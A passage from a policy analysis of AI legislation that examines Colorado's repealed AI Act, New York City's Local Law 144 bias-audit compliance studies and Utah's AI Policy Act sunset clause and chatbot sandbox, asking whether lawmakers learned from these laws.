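All of these texts appeared at least 21 months before the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are due to begin. Schwab and colleagues describe the four bills as the only texts outside the EU that would combine binding duties on AI providers to assess risks, evaluate systems and report incidents.

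The bills have moved slowly, which has limited copying of the EU's design. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years. Chile's government offered a replacement text closely modelled on the EU's, and universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it, and two experts expected it to go no further in its present form. Delay can give lawmakers time to consider later evidence, although in Chile the obstacle was domestic opposition.

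Brazil's courts already have a narrower rule, a 2025 resolution on AI in the judiciary that requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours and allows corrective orders. Only two other provisions in the mapping, both from the EU, set a deadline for reporting and a consequence for missing it. Because the resolution covers one institution that keeps its own records, Brazil may learn from it well before passing a general law.

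There is little sign that other countries have changed their laws because the EU postponed its duties. The mapping closed three days after the EU's amendments took effect, too soon to record a response. In Korea, none of the eight amendment bills that 안 describes would delay the high-impact duties, and their sponsors give domestic reasons, such as security threats and the burden on companies. The Korean grace period is the clearest reaction to the EU's difficulties, and it came before the EU decided to postpone its duties.

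## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it applied

Colorado repealed its first AI law before the main duties took effect, whereas South Korea let its duties take effect but postponed enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, on 17 May 2024. He signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The 2024 law borrowed an untested design. Lawyers at Goodwin write in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that it followed the EU's approach of grading AI by risk, though with a narrower idea of risk. Colorado adopted the law about three months before the EU's Act entered into force. When Polis signed it, Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* suggested that it could give other states a model to follow.

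### What the 2024 law required

The law covered "consequential decisions", such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required developers of AI systems, and deployers such as the employers or banks that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This occurs when an AI system disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race or sex.

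To earn a legal presumption of reasonable care, an employer had to run a risk-management programme, assess the impact of its AI every year, tell people about the AI, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal to a human, according to Young, McKennie and Hereford's *Unintended Costs* (2025). The assessments covered a system's purpose, risks, data, performance and monitoring. According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024), developers also had to tell the attorney general about credible reports of discrimination, and each violation of the law could cost up to $20,000.

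The annual assessments would have been the law's best source of evidence, because employers and lenders would have had to record how well their systems performed. The public would not have seen most of the assessments, but the attorney general could have requested some.

### Two years of postponement

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs the AI Act; its duties are due to start on 1 February 2026 |
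| February 2025 | A legislative task force reports on possible changes |
| Spring 2025 | A bill to amend the law fails |
| 26 August 2025 | A special session moves the start to 30 June 2026 |
| March 2026 | The governor's working group agrees on a replacement |
| 9 April 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sues to block the law |
| 24 April 2026 | The US Justice Department joins the lawsuit on xAI's side |
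| 27 April 2026 | A federal court suspends enforcement |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs the replacement |
| 1 January 2027 | The replacement takes effect |

Polis had signed the 2024 law "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), and within weeks state leaders promised to revise it. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* describes a special session with four rival bills, more than 150 lobbyists and talks that collapsed. Legislators then settled for delaying the law until the end of June (The Colorado Sun, 2025).

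The court order covers both the law that xAI challenged and any replacement that legislators passed in the same session, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser*. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, may not penalise or investigate violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while a case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

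If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December 2026, for example, xAI has until 28 January. If the court then rules on 28 March, Weiser can act only on violations after 11 April, so companies could ignore the new law for its first 100 days without penalty. The National Law Review (2026) notes that the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot, so the case may end sooner.

### What the 2026 law keeps

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
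|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and annual impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Developers' documentation for deployers | Yes | Yes, but less of it |
| Notice that a system influences a decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
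| Correction of wrong data and human review | Yes | Yes, with review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Time to correct a violation before penalties | No fixed period | Usually 60 days, until 2030 |

The 2026 law applies to "automated decision-making technology," which includes older scoring software as well as modern AI. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers more decisions than the 2024 law, which applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision. The new law applies when the system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Goodwin thinks this probably lowers the threshold, while Byte Back (2026) describes the new test as narrower because the output must change the result.

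The 2026 law also tells courts to divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination cases, and it voids contracts that shift one company's liability to the other. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main sponsor of both laws, had wanted developers to test for discrimination. He told The Sum & Substance that the liability rules would still give companies a reason to check their products (*Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups*). He may be right, but a company that tests its software to prepare for a lawsuit has no reason to publish the results.

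The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the attorney general to report enforcement figures to legislators each January from 2028, including how many cases the office filed and how many companies failed to correct a violation in time. This requirement is in the same subsection as the 60-day correction period, which expires on 1 January 2030, so the law requires only two annual reports. Neither has to cover what happened to applicants or borrowers.

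Human review could provide a better measure. If reviewers overturned 20% of the loan refusals that applicants challenged, that would suggest how often the software was wrong, although people who challenge a refusal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Deployers must keep records to prove compliance, but the law does not require them to count reversals. A chatbot law that Colorado's legislators passed the same month is stricter about reporting. It requires companies to send the attorney general an annual report, which can include whatever measures the office needs to judge whether safeguards work.

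### What legislators knew when they replaced the law

Colorado lawmakers repealed the act without any information from applying it to companies. The closest thing they had to experience with the law was the state's own preparation for it.

The first organised review was the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025). Between August 2024 and January 2025, its members heard from technology companies, consumer and civil liberties groups, and state officials. They found apparent consensus on only a handful of minor changes. Several definitions remained unsettled, and members reported firm disagreement on the small business exemption, on giving companies time to correct violations, and on whether to keep the duty of care. The review was useful because ambiguous definitions can be found before a law applies, but it could not show whether the duty would reduce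 discrimination.

Polis's later working group reached a unanimous agreement in March 2026. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, said there were "many caveats" behind the yes votes, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). Supporters stressed the group's six months of negotiation when the bill reached a Senate committee on 5 May, according to Reed Smith (2026). Nobody testified against it, and the committee approved it 5–0, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). The vote shows that companies and consumer groups could accept the text.

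Estimates of the law's cost to the state rose sharply. In 2024 the legislature's nonpartisan staff included no money for state agencies in their estimate because they assumed the law covered none of the state's existing computer systems, though they expected costs to rise as agencies adopted AI. The courts disagreed. They thought the law would cover any work done inside an electronic system, and asked for about $674,000 and 7.6 staff for the first year. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports that by August 2025 the state budget director put the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis said it could reach $6 million.

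Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) helps explain why the first estimate did not last. Software companies had since added generative AI to many ordinary products, and the state's technology office had begun to catalogue its systems and check their risks. Officials had learned more about the software they used, but not about the effects of regulating it.

Estimates of the cost to businesses were weaker. Young and colleagues, at a Colorado think tank that promotes free enterprise, calculated that the law would reduce employment in six industries by about 40,000 jobs in 2030 and the state's gross domestic product by more than $4 billion. They assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1%. If the job losses are roughly proportional to that increase, a 0.1% increase would mean about 4,000 fewer jobs, and nobody had measured which increase was closer to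 the truth. They also left out most effects on consumers, so their calculation could not show whether the law's benefits outweighed its costs.

The replacement has the same gap. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules will cost companies.

It is harder to tell how much federal pressure shaped the bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation that singled out Colorado's law. News From The States reports that Rodriguez was unhappy with the narrower bill and presented it as a response to the administration's different direction on AI. But Rodriguez told The Sum & Substance that the bill's structure was not meant to satisfy federal concerns. The working group settled most of the text in March, before xAI sued,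 so the lawsuit cannot have produced the design. The lawsuit may have hurried the vote, since legislators introduced the bill on 1 May and had to finish by 13 May. The executive order came three months before the working group's text and could have influenced it.

### The copies in other states

Colorado's terms appeared in other states' bills when its own law had not yet taken effect. The Colorado text was also similar to a Connecticut bill from earlier in 2024, so some of the resemblance comes from a shared source.

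| Bill | What it had in common with Colorado's law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Senate Bill 2 (2024 and 2025) | Separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Passed the Senate in both years and died in the House |
| Virginia, House Bill 2094 (2025) | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions | Passed both chambers; the governor vetoed it in March 2025 |
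| Texas, House Bill 1709 (filed December 2024) | Duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, including impact assessments | Its sponsor replaced it with a much narrower bill, which became law in June 2025 |

The Texas law mainly bans certain intentional misuses of AI by private companies. None of these three bills put Colorado's central design into force. More broadly, Young and colleagues reported in August 2025 that 54% of states had attempted general AI legislation but, citing the International Association of Privacy Professionals, that only four had such a law. Some of those attempts used designs unrelated to Colorado's.

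In an information cascade, governments follow each other's choices, but here governors stopped the sequence early. Connecticut's governor, a Democrat, opposed the 2024 bill, and Virginia's, a Republican, objected to the burden on companies. Polis, also a Democrat, had voiced similar worries when he signed Colorado's act. These objections kept an untested design from spreading, but they rested on predictions about cost. They would have stopped the design even if it had been an inexpensive way to prevent much discrimination.

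Other states have regulated these decisions differently. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit AI use in employment that results in illegal discrimination. California's rules on automated decisions, written under its privacy law, take effect on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, stresses how much the two states' thresholds differ, because California's rules reach only businesses covered by its privacy law.

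### Federal attempts to override state laws

Differences like these are the main argument for a federal override. A company that hires nationwide may need separate notices, records and legal advice for each state, and much of that cost is the same for a firm with 60 employees as for one with 60,000. If each state's rules cost a company $20,000 a year, complying in ten states costs $200,000 a year, even if all ten laws protect applicants equally well. One national rule would remove most of the duplication.

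In 2025 Republicans in Congress pursued this aim by proposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. EPIC, a privacy organisation, notes that Polis supported it while 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The December 2025 executive order then set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and the administration followed with a legislative framework in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, so they stand unless a court blocks them or Congress acts.

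The Colorado lawsuit was the first in which the Justice Department joined a challenge to a state AI law. *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* sets out the department's argument that the state violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The department objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. It told the court that companies would adjust their systems by race or sex to meet this duty. No court has ruled on the argument, and the repeal may mean that none will. A ruling would establish whether other states could adopt a similar duty.

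The reply to the patchwork argument is that states can serve as laboratories, because researchers need places with different rules to compare. Suppose software wrongly rejects 10% of loan applicants in 2026, both in Colorado and in states without such a law, and two years later wrongly rejects 8% in Colorado and 9% elsewhere. Better software probably explains one percentage point of Colorado's improvement, and the law explains the other. If Congress had imposed the same rule everywhere on the same day, researchers would see only a fall from 10% to 8% and might credit the law with all of it.

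The form of a federal override would also affect what researchers can learn. A moratorium with no federal rule would leave them no duties to study. A uniform federal rule would create duties but prevent comparisons between states, unless Congress started the duties at different times in different places. A federal minimum that states could exceed would preserve some variation, but also some of the duplication that companies complain about.

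Variation among state laws has not by itself produced much evidence so far. Colorado's AI Act differed from other states' laws for two years but never applied. Companies can also make states harder to compare by giving Colorado's notices to customers everywhere. A few well-chosen designs and some states without rules would give researchers enough to compare, so they don't need fifty separate regimes. If every state had copied Colorado, companies would have had their uniform rule, but researchers would have lost the comparison even if Congress had done nothing.

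### Lock-in or learning

Colorado's repeal is clear evidence against lock-in. The state abandoned the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments within two years, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports overwhelming majorities for the replacement in both chambers. The original act's sponsor led the effort to replace it. Other states' bills did not stop Colorado from changing its law.

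But lock-in grows mainly after duties apply, and Colorado repealed its law before then, so its experience is weak evidence of how easily the EU could drop high-risk rules that had applied for five years. Even before it applied, the Colorado law was hard to change. The governor wanted revisions on the day he signed it, yet legislators agreed only after a failed bill, a special session and an approaching deadline. Much of the law's structure also survived the repeal, including the split between developers and deployers and the focus on consequential decisions.

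The case that lawmakers did not learn from the act is stronger. Legislators replaced one untested set of duties with another without measuring discrimination, the accuracy of decisions or the cost to companies. Other states still cannot learn from Colorado whether annual impact assessments protect job applicants.

The best defence of Colorado's process is that some errors are visible before a law applies, and that it would have been wasteful to make thousands of companies build programmes around a text its own sponsors meant to rewrite. Legislators learned which definitions caused trouble and which duties both sides would accept. They also moved towards a more familiar design. Goodwin compares the new notices to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, under which Americans have long received explanations when a credit report counts against them. A legislature could study how well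 those notices have worked over half a century, but it has no such record for the 2024 design, which never applied.

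## New York City's bias-audit law: the case with measured compliance

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software tested every year for race and sex bias and to publish the results. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, and researchers have individually checked hundreds of employers for compliance. Colorado, by contrast, repealed its AI Act before anyone had to comply with it.

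The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the mayor neither signed nor vetoed it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, published two drafts of the detailed rules before the final version. The start was delayed from January to July 2023.

### The duties, and who decides whether they apply

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request an alternative, though they need not offer one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

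The law sets no passing score for audits, and the department's guidance says employers need not act on the results, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, though other discrimination laws still apply. The law is therefore weaker than early coverage suggested. When the bill passed, *A new bill would limit employers' use of A.I. hiring tools* (O'Brien, 2021) described it as a ban on A.I. hiring tools unless a yearly audit could show that they would not discriminate.

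The department's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a written test 25%, the law covers the software. If the employer raises the interview to 40% and cuts the test to 20%, the law no longer covers it. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and the employer does not have to tell anyone what it decided.

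### Working out an impact ratio

The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software sends 150 men and 108 women to the next stage.

- Men: 150 ÷ 500 = 30%
- Women: 108 ÷ 400 = 27%
- Impact ratio for women: 27 ÷ 30 = 0.90

Men, the group with the highest selection rate, have a ratio of 1.00. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but does not adopt the 0.80 threshold.

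The impact ratio shows whether the software passes groups at different rates. It does not show whether the rejected applicants were qualified, so a tool that rejected people at random would score close to 1.00. It also does not cover age or disability, the later stages of hiring, or how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants.

When a tool scores people instead of choosing them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, pointed out this weakness before the law applied. They work for Holistic AI, a company that later carried out many of the audits.

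### 18 audit reports from 391 employers

The main study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024). In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list made up mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and they checked everything the students found.

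| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both a notice and an audit report. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They found the search frustrating. On average they clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, and they often ran out of time.

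The researchers then emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the search had missed. One company used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

### Why a missing report is hard to interpret

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. The study lists seven reasons why a searcher might find nothing, and the law's text suggests that whether an employer complied depends on which reason applies.

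| Reason | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it was wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It paid for an audit but kept the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
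| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can confirm that an employer complied but not that it failed to. Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 posted reports, but outsiders don't know how many were required to. The compliance rate would be 70% if the law covered 20 of those employers and 10% if it covered 140.

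This makes the law hard to enforce and a poor source of evidence. If the number of reports doubled, employers might be complying more or might have bought more software, and if it fell, they might be ignoring the law or have stopped using the tools.

Letting companies judge whether a rule applies to them is normal, as the study acknowledges, and a regulator with inspectors can check their judgement. But Local Law 144 relies mainly on public information, which an employer can withhold by privately deciding that the law doesn't apply to it. The study recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. One drawback is that employers would lose a reason to give software less weight in their decisions. A lighter remedy would be to require employers to declare the tools they consider exempt.

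Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio below 0.80 could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year for a violation repeated daily. In interviews for a companion study, auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. They also thought many tools, perhaps most, would fall below 0.80. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the Cornell students found were that low. Selective publication would produce this pattern, although the study could not prove that it happened.

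### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had audits among them. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the previous year's record.

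In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.80. The contrast with the nine in 386 is less surprising than it looks, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count. Chance can also produce low ratios in small groups. Still, some employers evidently publish unfavourable figures. All the low ratios came from comparisons involving race, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

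Missing information is a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose the software also assessed 100 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 100 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 108 ÷ 500, or 21.6%, and the ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. If all 100 were women and it advanced them, the ratio would rise to 1.39. When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to belong to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.80.

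Other defects make the audits hard to compare:

- Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, so the audit on a company's website may contain little from its own hiring.
- Some audits used test data instead of real applicants, and at least one generated the scores with a random-number function.
- More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1.00, which is impossible under the law's formula. Auditors had disagreed about which group to use for comparison.

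*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law up to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

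The gap suggests that the department's reviewers missed a lot, but it does not give a citywide violation rate. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The sample therefore included only employers that had published something.

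The department relied on complaints to find the rest. It had received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information line, and nine never reached the department. Staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who never received a notice may not know that software assessed them.

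Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then ran the department, had already explained some of the difficulty to the City Council. She testified that the agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new money for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the law's design was unlikely to produce much evidence either way.

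*Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power. If the Comptroller is right, the city could enforce the law much more actively without amending it.

### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These are signs of intent, but published investigations or fines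 under Local Law 144 would be better evidence of a change.

Federal and state changes are also shifting employers' legal risks in opposite directions. Burrows, a former head of the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against practices that disadvantage a group, even without intent. Weakening that rule would make it less risky for employers to publish bad audit results, but New York State has amended its own human rights law on this point, which makes publishing them riskier.

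The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately requires the city to study how automated tools affect its own employees, including how it hires them. The city could use its hiring records to compare results before and after it adopted a tool, but the law does not require that comparison or set a deadline for finishing the study.

### Who used the findings

The research has had its most visible effect in New York, where it supplied the list of companies that the department checked. The Comptroller's review of those checks led the department to promise new procedures. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) wrote up their experience in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* with the stated aim of helping other cities and states draft similar laws.

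Several later laws do avoid particular weaknesses in New York's.

| Weakness in New York | A different approach |
|---|---|
| The law covers software only if it outweighs every other criterion | Colorado's 2026 law covers output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision |
| Employers that consider their tools exempt need not tell anyone | The EU will require providers to register systems that they consider exempt from its high-risk rules |
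| Enforcement can lapse without anyone noticing | Colorado's attorney general must report case numbers to legislators, at least for two years |
| A bad result has no direct consequence | Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 |

The table does not show that these legislators learned from New York. EU negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, before the Cornell results came out. Colorado's wording emerged from two years of bargaining over the state's own earlier law, and Illinois extended an existing discrimination statute. Showing that the findings changed a clause would take committee records or interviews with its drafters. Business groups have noticed the findings. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), for example, presents the Comptroller's review and the Illinois law together as signs of where regulation is heading.

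The alternatives don't fix the evidence problem either. Illinois's ban gives employers a stronger reason to avoid bias but, like the EU's database, produces no figures on how applicants fared. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator keep every audit in one public place.

### How the law meets the five conditions

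Local Law 144 meets the first condition because its duties have applied for more than three years, though employers have had little reason to fear a penalty. It fails much of the second condition because outsiders can see which employers complied but can't tell which employers were required to.

The law comes closer than the other AI laws covered so far to recording an outcome. An impact ratio based on real applicants measures how people fared, whereas a registry entry or a risk plan does not. But the figures cover only employers that chose to publish, and many of the figures leave out a large number of applicants.

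Researchers have almost nothing to compare the ratios with. The law did not require employers to calculate them for years before 2023 or for decisions by human recruiters, and employers elsewhere have no duty to publish them. Researchers could follow a tool from year to year only where somebody saved its old audits.

The first study of the law appeared within about a year after enforcement began, before South Korea passed its AI law and Colorado replaced its own. Legislators in both places could have learned from it how to draft a law of this kind, but not what such a law achieves.

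Nobody knows whether hiring in New York has become less biased. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the software even though the city was not enforcing the law. If, for example, their tools had an impact ratio of 0.90 and their human recruiters have one of 0.85, applicants are now worse off. Employers that no longer use a tool also have no ratio to publish.

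## Utah's law with an expiry date, and the record of sunset clauses

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 and created a state office to study AI and supervise trials of it. The Act's sunset clause would have closed the office after a year unless the legislature renewed it. Legislators extended the deadline in 2025, when the office's first trial was about three months old, and the next deadline is 1 July 2027.

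A sunset clause should work against lock-in, because a law's supporters have to win a second vote to keep it. Whether legislators also learn from the law depends on what evidence they have by that vote and whether anyone makes them look at it.

### What the 2024 Act created

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), the bill behind the Act, created two disclosure duties. People in licensed occupations, such as nurses and accountants, had to tell clients whenever the clients were dealing with generative AI. Other businesses covered by consumer protection law had to disclose it only if a customer asked. The maximum fine was $2,500 per violation. A business could not defend itself against a consumer protection claim by blaming its chatbot.

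The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs what the Act calls a learning laboratory. It periodically sets a learning agenda, a short list of questions to study. Before 30 November each year, it reports its findings and any laws it recommends to a legislative committee.

The laboratory includes a regulatory sandbox. A company that thinks a state rule blocks its product can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which relaxes the rule for that company or reduces its fines. Under the 2024 Act, an agreement could last 12 months, with one 12-month extension. The company had to show that the benefits to consumers might outweigh the risks and have a plan to monitor those risks. The agreement limited how widely the company could use the product and listed safeguards. Companies had to report any harm to consumers immediately, and the office had to work with them to set benchmarks and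 assess outcomes.

On paper, this came much closer to an experiment than the laws of Colorado or New York City did.

### The expiry date and who reviews it

Utah put an expiry date only on the part of its Act that gathers evidence, the chapter on the office and its laboratory, which was originally set for repeal on 1 May 2025. The disclosure duties for businesses were in a different part of the state code with no expiry date, and the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) moved them to a new chapter that has none either. Many summaries incorrectly describe the whole Act as temporary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, for example, explains the 2025 extension as keeping the Act's provisions in force.

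The same bill narrowed the disclosure duties. Licensed professionals now have to disclose AI only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health or financial data or give legal or medical advice. Other businesses have to disclose it only when asked a clear and unambiguous question. A business is safe from enforcement if its chatbot identifies itself at the start and throughout a conversation. The original duties had applied for about ten months when legislators took up these changes, but the Act had never required anyone to track how many businesses complied or whether customers noticed.

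Extending the office took less time. A separate bill to extend it entered the Senate on 24 February 2025 and had passed both chambers by 7 March, according to LegiPlex's *Utah Senate Bill SB0332* (2025). The Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) lists the new repeal date as 1 July 2027, which the legislature's 2026 changes to the office did not alter.

Utah formally reviews some laws before they expire. Under the Utah Code's *Guidelines for conduct of review*, a committee must begin its review at least a year before the expiry date, and the responsible agency must explain what public purpose the law was meant to serve. Other laws can expire without a review. The Utah Legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) lists about 70 provisions that require a review and 23 that don't. The AI Policy Act is in the second group, as it was in 2024, so a committee may review it but doesn't have to.

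### From a study of chatbots to a law on chatbots

The office chose mental health chatbots as its first topic, and the state passed a law on them within a year of the Act taking effect.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 May 2024 | The Act takes effect |
| 8 July 2024 | The learning laboratory opens |
| 2 December 2024 | The state announces its first sandbox agreement, with ElizaChat |
| Late March 2025 | The governor signs House Bill 452 on mental health chatbots |
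| 7 May 2025 | House Bill 452 takes effect |

ElizaChat is a Utah company whose app lets teenagers talk about relationships, emotions and goals, and schools can offer it to their students. Utah allows only licensed people to practise therapy, so a chatbot that provided it could break the law. According to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025), the agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct such lapses and required it to alert trusted adults in severe cases.

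The pilot was meant to test how well the app detects signs of distress and passes the case to a person. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased introduction in school districts and regular company reports on safety and outcomes, but gives no results.

House Bill 452 became law less than four months after the state announced the agreement, so legislators had at most that much data from the pilot. They probably had much less, because the state described ElizaChat in its December announcement as a company "developing an app" (TechBuzz News, 2024).

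The main ideas in the bill came from consultation. The slides for the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) describe a survey of licensed professionals, a listening tour, panels and focus groups, and state that the office was already working on legislative language. They contain no test results, and their only evidence of harm is reports from about 5% of Utah therapists that AI had harmed a client, and news of a suicide linked to the chatbot company Character AI.

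| What the office proposed in 2024 | What House Bill 452 requires |
|---|---|
| No sale of transcripts or client data | Companies may not sell users' health information or messages, or share them except in limited cases |
| Limits on advertising | Chatbots must label advertisements and may not use conversations to target them |
| Clear disclosure of what the app can and cannot do | Chatbots must tell users that they are AI and not human |
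| Legal protection for developers who follow clinical practice and monitor harm | Companies that file and follow a detailed safety policy get a defence against licensing claims |

The survey suggested a real problem, but it did not show which rule would reduce it. Some of the rules hardly needed a trial. For example, a legislature does not have to measure the damage before it bans companies from selling what people tell a chatbot in a crisis. But a pilot could have tested whether reminding distressed users that the chatbot is not human changes how they behave.

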